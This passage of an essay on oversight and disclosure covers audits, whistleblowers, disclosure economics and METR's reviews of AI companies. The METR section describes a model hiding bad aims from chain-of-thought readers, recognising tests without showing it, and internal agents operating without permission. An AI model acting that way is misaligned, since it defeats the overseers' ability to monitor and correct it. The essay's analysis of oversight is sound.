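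The question matters to anyone who wants to copy the scheme for company accounts, or for outside reviews of AI developers, because some parts are much easier to adopt than others. A stock exchange could easily collect audit fees and pay the auditors itself. Random assignment would be harder for a multinational company, since few firms can audit one and a new auditor needs time to learn the business. Back-checks were cheap in Gujarat because an engineer can repeat a chimney reading in a day, but repeating a bank's audit would cost nearly as much as the original. A regulator could instead repeat selected parts, such as the confirmation of cash, which would have been enough to expose the fraud at Wirecard.

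Back-checks can also miss the same violations as the audits they test. The engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings at outlets that both could see, so a factory that discharged waste through a hidden pipe would have passed both visits.

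## Whistleblowers and leaks

A factory's workers would probably know about a hidden waste pipe that outside auditors had missed. A whistleblower is someone with such inside knowledge who reports wrongdoing to a superior, an official or the public. A leaker gives out confidential information without permission, usually to a journalist, whether or not it reveals wrongdoing.

### How much comes from insiders

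The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys its members, who investigate fraud, about their cases. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal auditors 15%, managers' reviews 13% and external auditors about 2%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly 24% of all the cases.

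These figures cover only discovered frauds, and each investigator reported just the largest one they had worked on since January 2024. About 22% of the respondents were internal auditors and 2% were external auditors, which may also skew the results. A bigger problem is that 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of an employer's assets, while only 6% involved false financial statements, which are what external auditors mainly look for. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often auditors catch a company that misleads them. Many tips also stayed inside the organisation. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal reporting channel most often told their direct supervisor.

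In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) studied frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at large American companies. Employees exposed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, auditors 14%, the media 14% and the SEC 6%. People and bodies with an explicit duty to find fraud exposed 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and slightly more than half afterwards.

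In both studies, employees exposed about a fifth to a quarter of the frauds that came to light. That is a large share for people whose jobs usually don't involve detecting fraud, although regulators and auditors together exposed more of the corporate cases. Dyck and colleagues also found that financial rewards helped to expose fraud without increasing frivolous suits. These rewards come from an American law that lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of what the government recovers.

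### What insiders added

In 1971, most of what Congress knew about the FBI came from what its director, J. Edgar Hoover, told the committees that funded it. That March, burglars from outside the bureau broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and stole more than a thousand documents that no insider had disclosed. They mailed copies to newspapers and to two members of Congress, who returned theirs to the FBI. One document carried an unexplained codename, COINTELPRO. Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued for the files about it, and in late 1973 the FBI released the first of them, which described a secret campaign to disrupt political groups.

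Japan's nuclear regulator had inspection records from the Tokyo Electric Power Company that showed no cracks in certain reactor parts. Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected the Fukushima Daiichi plant for General Electric, wrote to the government in 2000 that he had found a cracked steam dryer there in 1989 and that the companies had concealed it. The regulator gave his name to Tokyo Electric and told the company to inspect itself. Two years later, the regulator announced 29 suspected cases of falsified records. Tokyo Electric's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

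Wirecard's auditor had signed clean opinions, and the company denied any fraud. Pav Gill, the company's senior lawyer in Singapore, had internal documents about suspected forged contracts. Wirecard's head office took over the investigation he had helped start, and he left under pressure in 2018. His documents then reached the *Financial Times*. Within days of the newspaper's reports, Singapore's police searched Wirecard's offices, while the German financial regulator BaFin banned short selling of its shares. Both authorities had the same published allegations, so an insider's evidence achieves little if the review body has already decided whom to believe.

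Overseers sometimes already know what a leak reveals. In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists at home, and within weeks the Senate set up the Church Committee. But in 1973, shortly before he became the agency's director, William Colby had told the heads of the responsible subcommittees about the CIA's list of its own possible offences. Lucien Nedzi, who chaired the House subcommittee, had read the list. Hersh's article alerted voters and forced Congress to act on what a few of its members already knew.

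George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, noticed in 1992 that one reactor's staff routinely moved all its fuel into the storage pool during refuelling. The safety analysis behind the plant's licence assumed that they would normally move only a third. NRC staff had known about the practice for years without treating it as a violation. Galatis added the warning that the pool's cooling system might not cope with so much hot fuel. He petitioned the NRC in 1995, and *Time* put his story on its cover the following March. All three Millstone reactors were soon shut, and the one Galatis had raised concerns about never reopened.

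The FISA court and the intelligence committees already knew about the phone records programme that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed in June 2013. The court had approved it since 2006, but did not write a full opinion explaining why it was legal until two months after the leak. Snowden's disclosure let opponents challenge the programme in open court. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise it, and Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records.

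In August 2001 Sherron Watkins warned Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, in a letter that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Enron gave the matter to its usual law firm, which did not examine the accounting in depth and concluded that no wider investigation was necessary. Watkins never reached an outside reviewer before the company began to collapse. Congressional investigators found her letter in January 2002, after the bankruptcy.

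### The lawful route for intelligence employees

American intelligence employees who give secrets to a journalist risk prison, so Congress created a lawful route in 1998. An employee can take an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of the law in an intelligence activity, to an inspector general. The Intelligence Community Inspector General, whose office covers 18 intelligence organisations, has 14 days to decide whether a complaint appears credible. If the complaint appears credible, the inspector general sends it to the director of national intelligence, who must forward it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. Otherwise, the employee may still contact the committees, but must first get the director's instructions on how to do so securely. The law sets no deadline for those instructions.

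In 2025 an employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. The complainant's lawyers give a chronology in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026). The complaint, complete by 21 May, alleged that somebody had restricted a highly classified report and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime, both for political purposes. Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, decided in early June that the allegations would be urgent if true, but could not tell whether they were credible. On 6 June the employee asked for instructions on contacting Congress.

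Three days later, after receiving new evidence, Johnson found the first allegation not credible and still could not assess the second. The employee learned of this only in February 2026. Meanwhile the inspector general's office asked for the instructions at least once a month.

Gabbard's account differs. According to Newsday, she said she had believed the matter was over when Johnson found the complaint not credible, and that she acted immediately when the inspector general's office told her otherwise in December. On 2 February 2026 Christopher Fox, the new inspector general, made the complaint available to the Gang of Eight. They could read it but could not keep it or take notes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. When members asked for the underlying intelligence report, Gabbard's office refused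 to provide an unredacted copy, citing executive privilege, according to a letter from the senior Democrats on both committees, published in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026). The Democrats also complained in the letter that the employee still had no instructions on 24 February.

The complaint about Gabbard may well be weak. Fox wrote that he would not have called it urgent, according to PBS's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*, and Republicans dismissed it. But the employee needed instructions from Gabbard, the subject of the complaint, and almost eight months passed between the employee's request and the day any member of Congress read the complaint. Members then judged it from a redacted text, without the report it was about.

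Fox (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, told the House intelligence committee that agencies control access to their own records and routinely delay his investigators. His office received 52 urgent complaints over five fiscal years. In January 2026, while he was reviewing an urgent complaint about another agency, his staff asked that agency's inspector general whether it had a review under way. The inspector general's office replied that it knew of no "responsive documents", though it had begun a review eight days earlier. When his 14 days to review the complaint ran out, Fox was not confident that he had the evidence he needed.

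Fox was asking Congress for criminal investigators and stronger powers, so he had a reason to stress these obstacles, but his example is specific enough for the committee to check. It also suggests how delay can defeat a good complaint. An inspector general who cannot get the records within 14 days may be unable to find a true allegation credible, and the employee must then wait for instructions, which the law sets no deadline for issuing.

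### Retaliation

Sugaoka lost his career in the nuclear industry, Galatis left the industry, and Gill left Wirecard. Two days after Watkins met Lay, a lawyer advised Enron on the risks of dismissing her and noted that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

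The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud at listed companies, but the share of detected frauds that employees revealed fell from 21% to 16% after the act, CFO magazine reported. The change rests on few cases and may partly reflect better work by auditors and regulators. Zingales blamed most of it on employees having no incentive to speak. Legal protection lets employees who lose their jobs go to court, perhaps for years, but a reward gives them some reason to accept that risk.

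Retaliation can also push a complaint out of an agency's internal channels. In October 2026 Jill Fields, a former FBI intelligence analyst, wrote to a Senate subcommittee that Justice Department and White House directives had led to investigations of people in Los Angeles merely for protesting against immigration raids. The Government Accountability Project, which represents her, states in *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026) that she first raised her concerns internally and that reprisals then forced her out. These are her allegations, and the subcommittee would need FBI records to test them.

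The officials who receive complaints may be vulnerable too. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that President Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general. An inspector general who expects to be fired has a reason to go easy on the agency.

### False tips and harmful leaks

Insiders can be wrong or lie. An Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The German service kept American analysts from questioning him before the 2003 war, yet Secretary of State Colin Powell presented his story to the UN Security Council. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. An insider's claims deserve attention, but the review body still needs independent evidence.

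An honest tip may also be incomplete, because an employee usually sees only part of what happened. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine without having heard it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, under Tulsi Gabbard, later accused the inspector general who handled the complaint of relying on second-hand testimony. Such testimony does warrant caution, but overseers could tell from the complaint which document to request. The complaint led the White House to release a record of the call, which confirmed that Trump had asked for an investigation of Joe Biden.

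Sorting tips takes staff. Fox reported that in six months his office handled 1,177 new hotline contacts, completed 11 investigations and processed seven urgent complaints. The figures do not show how many contacts were false.

Leaks to the public carry an additional risk, because nobody can limit who reads them. In December 1975 gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, after a magazine had named him. The agency's defenders blamed the publicity and used his death against the Church Committee, which had not named him. Others pointed out that his address was already well known in Athens. The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that most of the documents Snowden took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Officials also said that terrorists changed how they communicated after his leaks, but most of the evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it properly.

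A leak can also lead the government to share less with official reviewers, as the administration planned to do with Congress after the Iran leak of June 2025.

### Staff at AI companies

In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lasting promises not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, had refused to sign. The company then dropped the condition. Few people outside an AI developer can see its unreleased models or internal tests, so such an agreement could keep a problem from reaching anyone who might act on it.

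California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe the risk exists. They may report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over them at the company or an authorised investigator, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The list does not include journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

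SB 53's explicit protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only employees who assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An engineer on another team who finds a dangerous test result may therefore have less protection than a colleague on the safety team. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activities of the federal government. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises this exclusion because lawful activities can still be dangerous. But SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who knows that a company's safety report is misleading can report a violation of the law without having to show that a catastrophe is likely.

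The European Union's whistleblowing directive protects a wider group, covering contractors and suppliers as well as employees. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, though according to artificialintelligenceact.eu some member states may be slow to put this into effect. People who work with providers of general-purpose AI models can also use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to send documents to the Commission's AI Office and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Those questions matter because a single message may be too vague to investigate. The directive is probably of little help to an employee in San Francisco whose American employer retaliates, but the anonymous channel could still be useful.

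The United States has no equivalent federal law. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect staff who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Staff who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double their lost pay, according to *S. 1792*, a page on the bill tracker Legisletter. In June 2026 the page still listed the bill as waiting in its first committee. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress sits in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

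## What the cases share, and when an interested party's word can be relied on

The table compares eleven failures of review. The last column gives the time, as nearly as the evidence allows, from the first wrong or incomplete account to the day the review body learned what was missing.

| Review body | What it heard | What was missing | Who exposed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA court, on Carter Page | Page had met powerful Russians and served as a go-between | His denials, and his past contact with the CIA | The Justice Department's inspector general | Over 3 years |
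| FISA court, on phone records | Every number on the NSA's alert list had met the legal test | Only about one in nine had | The Justice Department | Up to 2 years 8 months |
| High Court in London, on Agent X | MI5 had never confirmed that X was an informant | An officer had done so to a reporter | The BBC, from its own recordings | 3 years |
| Senate intelligence committee, on CIA interrogations | A mild account of the methods | How brutal they were | The committee's staff, after a newspaper story | About 6 years |
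| Congress's intelligence committees, on arms for Iran | Nothing | The sales | The press | 10 months |
| NRC, on Davis-Besse | The 1996 inspection covered the whole reactor lid | Staff had seen little more than half of it | Repair workers, who found the corrosion by accident | About 5 months |
| Japan's nuclear regulator, on Fukushima Daiichi | Certain reactor parts had no cracks | A cracked steam dryer | An inspector who had worked there for General Electric | 11 years |
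| IAEA, on Iraq | Broadly correct figures for declared material | A secret enrichment programme | International inspectors, with new powers after the Gulf War | Years |
| Arthur Andersen, on Enron's Chewco | Outsiders had enough of their own money at risk | A cash reserve behind their loan | Enron, after the SEC began asking | 4 years |
| EY, on Wirecard | A trustee held large sums for the company | The money | Two Philippine banks, in reply to EY | 4 years |
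| Gujarat's pollution regulator | 7% of factories exceeded the dust limit | 59% did | Researchers who sent engineers to repeat the readings | Up to 13 years |

In eight of these cases, somebody other than the review body revealed the missing fact. The Senate staff, the IAEA and EY found it themselves, but only after a newspaper story, a war or a special investigation prompted them to look somewhere new.

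These cases are a biased sample, because a problem that a judge or an inspector catches on first reading rarely becomes a scandal. The FISA court made substantive changes to about a quarter of the matters it handled in the summer of 2013, and NRC inspectors record hundreds of findings. In the study of corporate fraud by Dyck and colleagues, people and bodies with a duty to look for fraud exposed slightly more than half the cases after 2002. Review in general therefore finds failures more often than these cases suggest. But it is about right to say that a dependent review body seldom finds a failure itself when only the overseen party has recorded the facts, because a careful reading of the papers does not help.

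Gujarat is the only case in the table that did not begin with a scandal, so its figures show what a regulator can miss in ordinary years.

### The duties compared

Every review body in the second table can cite a legal duty to tell the truth, but the duties differ considerably in what they cover and in the consequences of breaking them.

| Who owes the duty | What it covers | Who has detected breaches | What followed |
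|---|---|---|---|
| US government lawyers and agents, to the FISA court | All material facts, including unhelpful ones, and prompt correction of errors | The inspector general and the Justice Department | A public rebuke, a bar on staff under review, and probation for a lawyer who altered an email |
| MI5, to British courts | The same, in secret hearings | The BBC | An apology, a settlement and no contempt proceedings |
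| US intelligence agencies, to Congress's committees | Illegal activities, serious failures, significant operations and whatever the committees request | The press and committee staff | Political damage, since the law sets no penalty |
| Nuclear plant owners, to the NRC | Complete and accurate submissions, and notice of significant safety information within two working days | Investigators, after a chance discovery | Fines, a $28 million settlement and two convictions |
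| Managers of listed US companies, to auditors and investors | Certified accounts and no misleading of auditors | Employees, regulators, auditors and journalists | Possible prosecution |
| States, to the IAEA | Declared nuclear material, and much more under the Additional Protocol | Inspectors, where they have access | A finding of breach by the agency's board, as against Iran in 2025 |

The duty to inform Congress is among the broadest and carries no legal penalty. Violating the NRC's rule can bring fines and prosecution, but FirstEnergy still sent false letters. Under all of these duties, the overseen party is the first to judge which facts matter. Punishment also tends to follow false statements, which leave a document, more than silence. One exception is Andrew Siemaszko, the Davis-Besse engineer whom a jury convicted of concealment but acquitted on two counts of false statements.

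Dye (2013), an accounting theorist, assumes that companies under a legal duty to disclose still weigh the costs and benefits of obeying it, including the size of the damages and the chance of eventually being caught. In the simplest version of that calculation, a company gains by hiding a fact whenever the benefit is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If one concealment in five is detected, the penalty has to exceed five times the gain to deter a company that reasons this way. If one in two were detected, the penalty would only have to exceed twice the gain. Legislators usually raise fines, but the first table suggests that detection is the weaker part of the system.

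### When evidence can be checked

Under some conditions, a review body can learn everything it needs without penalties. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. He can withhold any of the data but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product. Milgrom proves that the salesman reveals everything that matters to the buyer's decision, because the buyer assumes the worst about anything he withholds.

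Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates the reasoning with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students with at least 3.8 show their grades to an employer. The employer then expects a silent student to have 2.9, so every student above 2.9 gains by disclosing. Once they do, the employer expects a silent student to have 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a student with 2.0 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

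The employer can reason this way because every student has a grade average. Milgrom explicitly assumes that the buyer can verify a claim such as "I have reported everything I know". This amounts to assuming that the reviewer can check completeness, which most of the review bodies in the table could not do. The NRC came closest. It knew that FirstEnergy had inspected the lid in 1996, so it could have asked for any recording and treated a refusal as bad news. The judges in the Page case did not know that he had talked to an informant, so they could not infer anything from the FBI's silence.

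Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. A decision maker may not need competition if they think strategically, know which facts bear on the decision and understand what the parties want. Without that knowledge and strategic thinking, competition is not generally enough.

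People are often less sceptical than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the players on the other side trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Most review bodies get little such feedback. A judge who approves a wiretap, for example, usually never learns what the application left out.

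### When the evidence may not exist

Unravelling stops if the overseen party might have no information to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers an explanation for why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not change their company's future earnings. In Dye's model, the manager sometimes has no information and cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

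Suppose a plant's safety is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (terrible) to 1 (excellent), and its owner has evidence of it with probability p. The owner can show or hide the evidence but cannot fake it. If the owner shows nothing, the regulator rates the plant at c, the average safety of all plants whose owners show nothing. An owner therefore hides any result below c and shows any result above it.

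The silent plants are those without evidence, whose average quality is 1/2, and those hiding a result below c, whose average is c/2. Weighting each group by its size gives

c = [(1 − p)·½ + p·c·(c/2)] / [(1 − p) + p·c]

Multiplying out leaves p·c² + 2(1 − p)·c − (1 − p) = 0, and the solution is

c = s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − p).

If p is 0.75, then s is 0.5 and c is 1/3. Out of a hundred plants, 25 have no evidence and 25 are hiding theirs, so the regulator hears from only half of them. If p is 0.96, c falls to 1/6, and four plants have no evidence while 16 are hiding theirs. c falls to 0 only when p reaches 1, which gives Milgrom's full disclosure.

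In this model, the regulator rates the silent plants correctly on average, but it cannot tell the 25 dangerous plants from the 25 that have no records. The results that stay hidden are always the worst ones, which a safety regulator most needs to see. Owners with no evidence are also worse off, because the regulator rates their plants at 1/3 when the average quality is 1/2. The calculation assumes that the regulator knows p, but a FISA judge has no reliable figure for how often the FBI holds evidence against its own application.

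*Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) shows that the power to hide bad results also affects what a party does. An agent chooses in private between a project that certainly yields 4 and a gamble that yields 0 or 6 with equal chance, an average of 3. His reward is what an observer believes the project yielded. If the observer expects the safe project and takes silence to mean 4, the agent does better by gambling, because he can show a 6 and hide a 0. The observer learns to expect this, so the agent ends up with the worse project and a lower reward. Selective reporting therefore does harm even when nobody is deceived.

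### When nobody can check

According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical work on direct communication assumes either that a party can withhold information but not lie, or that nobody can verify what it says. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that a better-informed party whose claims can't be verified will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

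Suppose a plant owner tells the regulator how long a reactor can safely run before an inspection, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The regulator wants to allow exactly the safe time, and the owner wants slightly more, by an amount b. Exact figures are useless, because the owner would inflate them and the regulator would know it. But the owner can credibly say "short" or "long" if the cutoff between them is 1/2 − 2b.

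When owners want b = 0.1 more than their true figure, the line between "short" and "long" is at 0.3. The regulator allows 0.15 if it hears "short" and 0.65 if it hears "long", the middle of each range. An owner whose true figure is 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two allowances, so this owner gains nothing by switching. Owners below the line prefer "short" and owners above it prefer "long", so both words remain informative. As b grows, the line moves towards 0. When b reaches 1/4, the "short" range disappears, every owner says "long", and the regulator learns nothing from the answer.

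A reviewer can therefore rely on an interested party's unsupported word only when their aims are fairly close, and even then only as a rough guide. The aims of Wirecard's executives were far from EY's, yet EY accepted their verbal assurances on key questions. Real reports usually fall between the two kinds of model, since a liar runs some risk of punishment.

### What each remedy changes

A rule that requires records raises p. If every plant must film its inspections, the regulator knows that a film exists, and an owner who withholds it effectively admits a problem. Wirecard told KPMG that it had kept no formal minutes of its meetings with its partners. That excuse would not have worked if Wirecard had been required to keep them. But records help only if they are true, and the signed work order at Davis-Besse was false.

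External confirmation makes a claim checkable, though only a claim that somebody has made and that an independent party can judge.

Inspectors on site find some of the evidence themselves. In Dye's model this does not reduce the temptation to hide the rest, because an owner who is caught ends up no worse off than one who disclosed everything at the start. Inspection deters concealment only when owners who are caught are penalized, which is one reason to pair it with a legal duty to disclose.

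An overseer can learn more if it also hears from someone whose interests oppose the overseen party's. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that two partisans, each rewarded for making one side's case, can produce more information than one neutral investigator, who may gain little from finding evidence for both sides, because it cancels out. Milgrom and Roberts find that sufficiently opposed interests can make up for a decision maker who is neither well informed nor strategic. But an advocate needs information of its own to present, as the BBC had in the Agent X case and a FISA court amicus usually does not.

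In the model by Ben-Porath and colleagues, an agent takes too many risks when the agent can get evidence more easily than a hostile challenger, and becomes too cautious when the challenger has better access. The agent makes the best choice only when both are equally likely to have evidence. An intelligence agency that expected every setback to reach a determined critic might likewise avoid operations worth attempting.

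Adding another party that supplies information can also lead the existing one to disclose less. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) describes a recent result by Navin Kartik and co-authors in which disclosure is costly, several parties hold evidence and, under certain conditions, one party's disclosure replaces another's. Judge John Bates feared a similar drop in disclosure in the FISA court, though for a different reason, and the theory does not show that it would happen there.

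### Where the models fail

The basic models assume a reviewer who reads everything and understands it. Milgrom relaxed this in a model of a salesman and a buyer who can absorb only k of the N pieces of data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the k most favourable. Similarly, a regulator with time for only ten of a hundred test results would see the ten best. A sensible regulator can infer that the other ninety are no better than the worst of those ten, but not how bad they are.

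Readers also misunderstand what they read. Bertomeu and colleagues study companies that pay to publish a report that investors may misread. A company with mediocre news then gains by publishing, since investors may confuse it with a better one. If the cost is small, every company publishes. They use this result to explain why so many companies buy expensive, unreliable environmental ratings: not having one looks bad. A review body should therefore be slow to treat extensive disclosure as a sign of candor.

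Too much information can prevent effective review, just as too little can. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, defines "information capture" as the excessive use of information, and of the costs of handling it, to gain control over a regulator's decisions. American agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and almost nothing limits how much anyone may submit. A company or trade association can keep sending technical detail until poorer groups can no longer afford to follow the argument and the agency's staff have heard mostly one side. This can happen even when staff want to resist the industry or when those sending the information mean no harm. Courts protect themselves better, for example by limiting the length of appeal briefs.

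Wagner illustrates the imbalance with a preliminary count of contacts before the US Environmental Protection Agency published its proposed rules on toxic air pollution. The agency recorded an average of 153 contacts per rule with industry, 9 with state and local regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. Contacts are a crude measure of influence, since one good letter may matter more than many calls, and the agency did not have to record them all. Wagner also accepts that rules which attract public attention can escape the problem. In *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2011), Learner, the head of an environmental advocacy group, calls her arguments "strong and provocative".

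Wagner's work shows a problem with requiring complete disclosure. A company that fears punishment for leaving something out can protect itself by sending everything, and the important fact may then be buried in thousands of pages. The Senate's staff could get through much of the CIA's six million pages because they spent years on one subject, but the Environmental Protection Agency issues more than three hundred rules a year and cannot spend that long on each. Wagner proposes filters on what participants may submit, advocates for groups that cannot afford to take part, and less deference from judges when only one side took part.

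If the overseen party filtered the records, it could again leave some out. It would be safer to require a complete index of the records and let the reviewer choose which to open, much as American auditors now choose which items to confirm.

All of these models also assume that the party with the information knows the truth. Even the uninformed manager in Dye's model knows that he is uninformed and stays silent, whereas the NSA confidently gave the FISA court wrong descriptions of its own systems for years.

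An oversight body can remedy honest errors by requiring someone to measure what is happening, as the FISA court did when it ordered the government to find out how the FBI's participants filter worked.

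## Outside reviews of AI companies

Most of what the public knows about the risks of the strongest AI models comes from the companies that build them. A company tests a model, often uses it internally before release, and chooses which results to publish. So far, outsiders have checked these accounts mainly at the companies' invitation. The best documented checks are by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In its work on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, METR went from reading documents to analysing internal data on site within about a year.

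Companies do not pay METR for its reviews, so it avoids the conflict of interest that distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations, although companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units they use to measure usage. But METR still needs the companies' consent, and a company that dislikes a review can decline the next one.

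### Reading the company's case

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft on 20 August, and later gave the team a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team and sample data from earlier safety tests.

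METR then asked Anthropic to fill in an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which METR's conclusions would depend, stating whether it could confirm each one and briefly explaining its answer. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits OpenAI's answers with making the test results more trustworthy. One item on Anthropic's list asked the company to confirm that it knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. The answer to this question about completeness is only the company's word, which is the kind of evidence that financial auditors trust least.

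METR tried to make Anthropic's answers to its questions more reliable by asking the company to let employees read them, so that anyone who knew better could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time METR published, it had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency, though one employee can vouch for only a small part of the answers.

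Anthropic revised parts of its report after METR asked a follow-up question. Models like Claude write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called the *chain of thought*, and reviewers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and behave just as badly. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the first answer was dishonest. Anthropic had apparently not looked closely enough before METR asked.

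METR could not verify everything Anthropic told it, including its estimates of how much more computation, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. It still agreed that the risk was low, but listed three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in the first version of its review. Two of the significant issues were that a model might hide bad aims without ever writing them down, and that it might recognise a test without showing it. METR thought both unlikely to matter yet, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable, a reason that weakens as models improve.

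Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication because of a nondisclosure agreement, and changed nothing. It also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages Anthropic planned to cut from its own report. METR found the cuts small and reasonable, and persuaded Anthropic to summarise some of the omitted information.

Reading documents can also expose a weak argument. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found most of the evidence clearly presented. Two months later METR (2026) was much more critical of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from such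 surveys. The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions for that review. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company's case relied substantially on evidence it had not published, and METR did not assess whether it was right to withhold that evidence. Like an amicus at the FISA court, METR could identify flaws in an argument but could not search the underlying files.

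### Four companies at once

From mid-February to mid-March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate without permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and shared non-public information about what its models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR assessed companies rather than particular models, so it could repeat the assessment at regular intervals regardless of model releases.

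METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts could be published, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date to notify them, and made minor edits in response to their comments. For some earlier work, METR had needed the company's approval to publish at all.

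Companies could also leave the pilot silently at any point before they had approved the use of their information. By the economists' argument about disclosure, readers would suspect the worst of a company if METR announced its withdrawal, so companies with tolerable results would have a reason to stay. Without an announcement, readers can't tell a company that left from one METR never invited. The option to leave silently also gives a company leverage while METR is drafting. Still, METR may have needed to offer it to get four competitors to start.

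The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note to the reader.

METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Dropping a claim one cannot defend is ordinary good practice. Avoiding comparisons does more harm, because the report then puts no pressure on a company that lags its rivals on safety. METR stands by its conclusions and has been unusually open about these compromises,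 whereas Arthur Andersen's partners weighed their dependence on Enron in a private meeting.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

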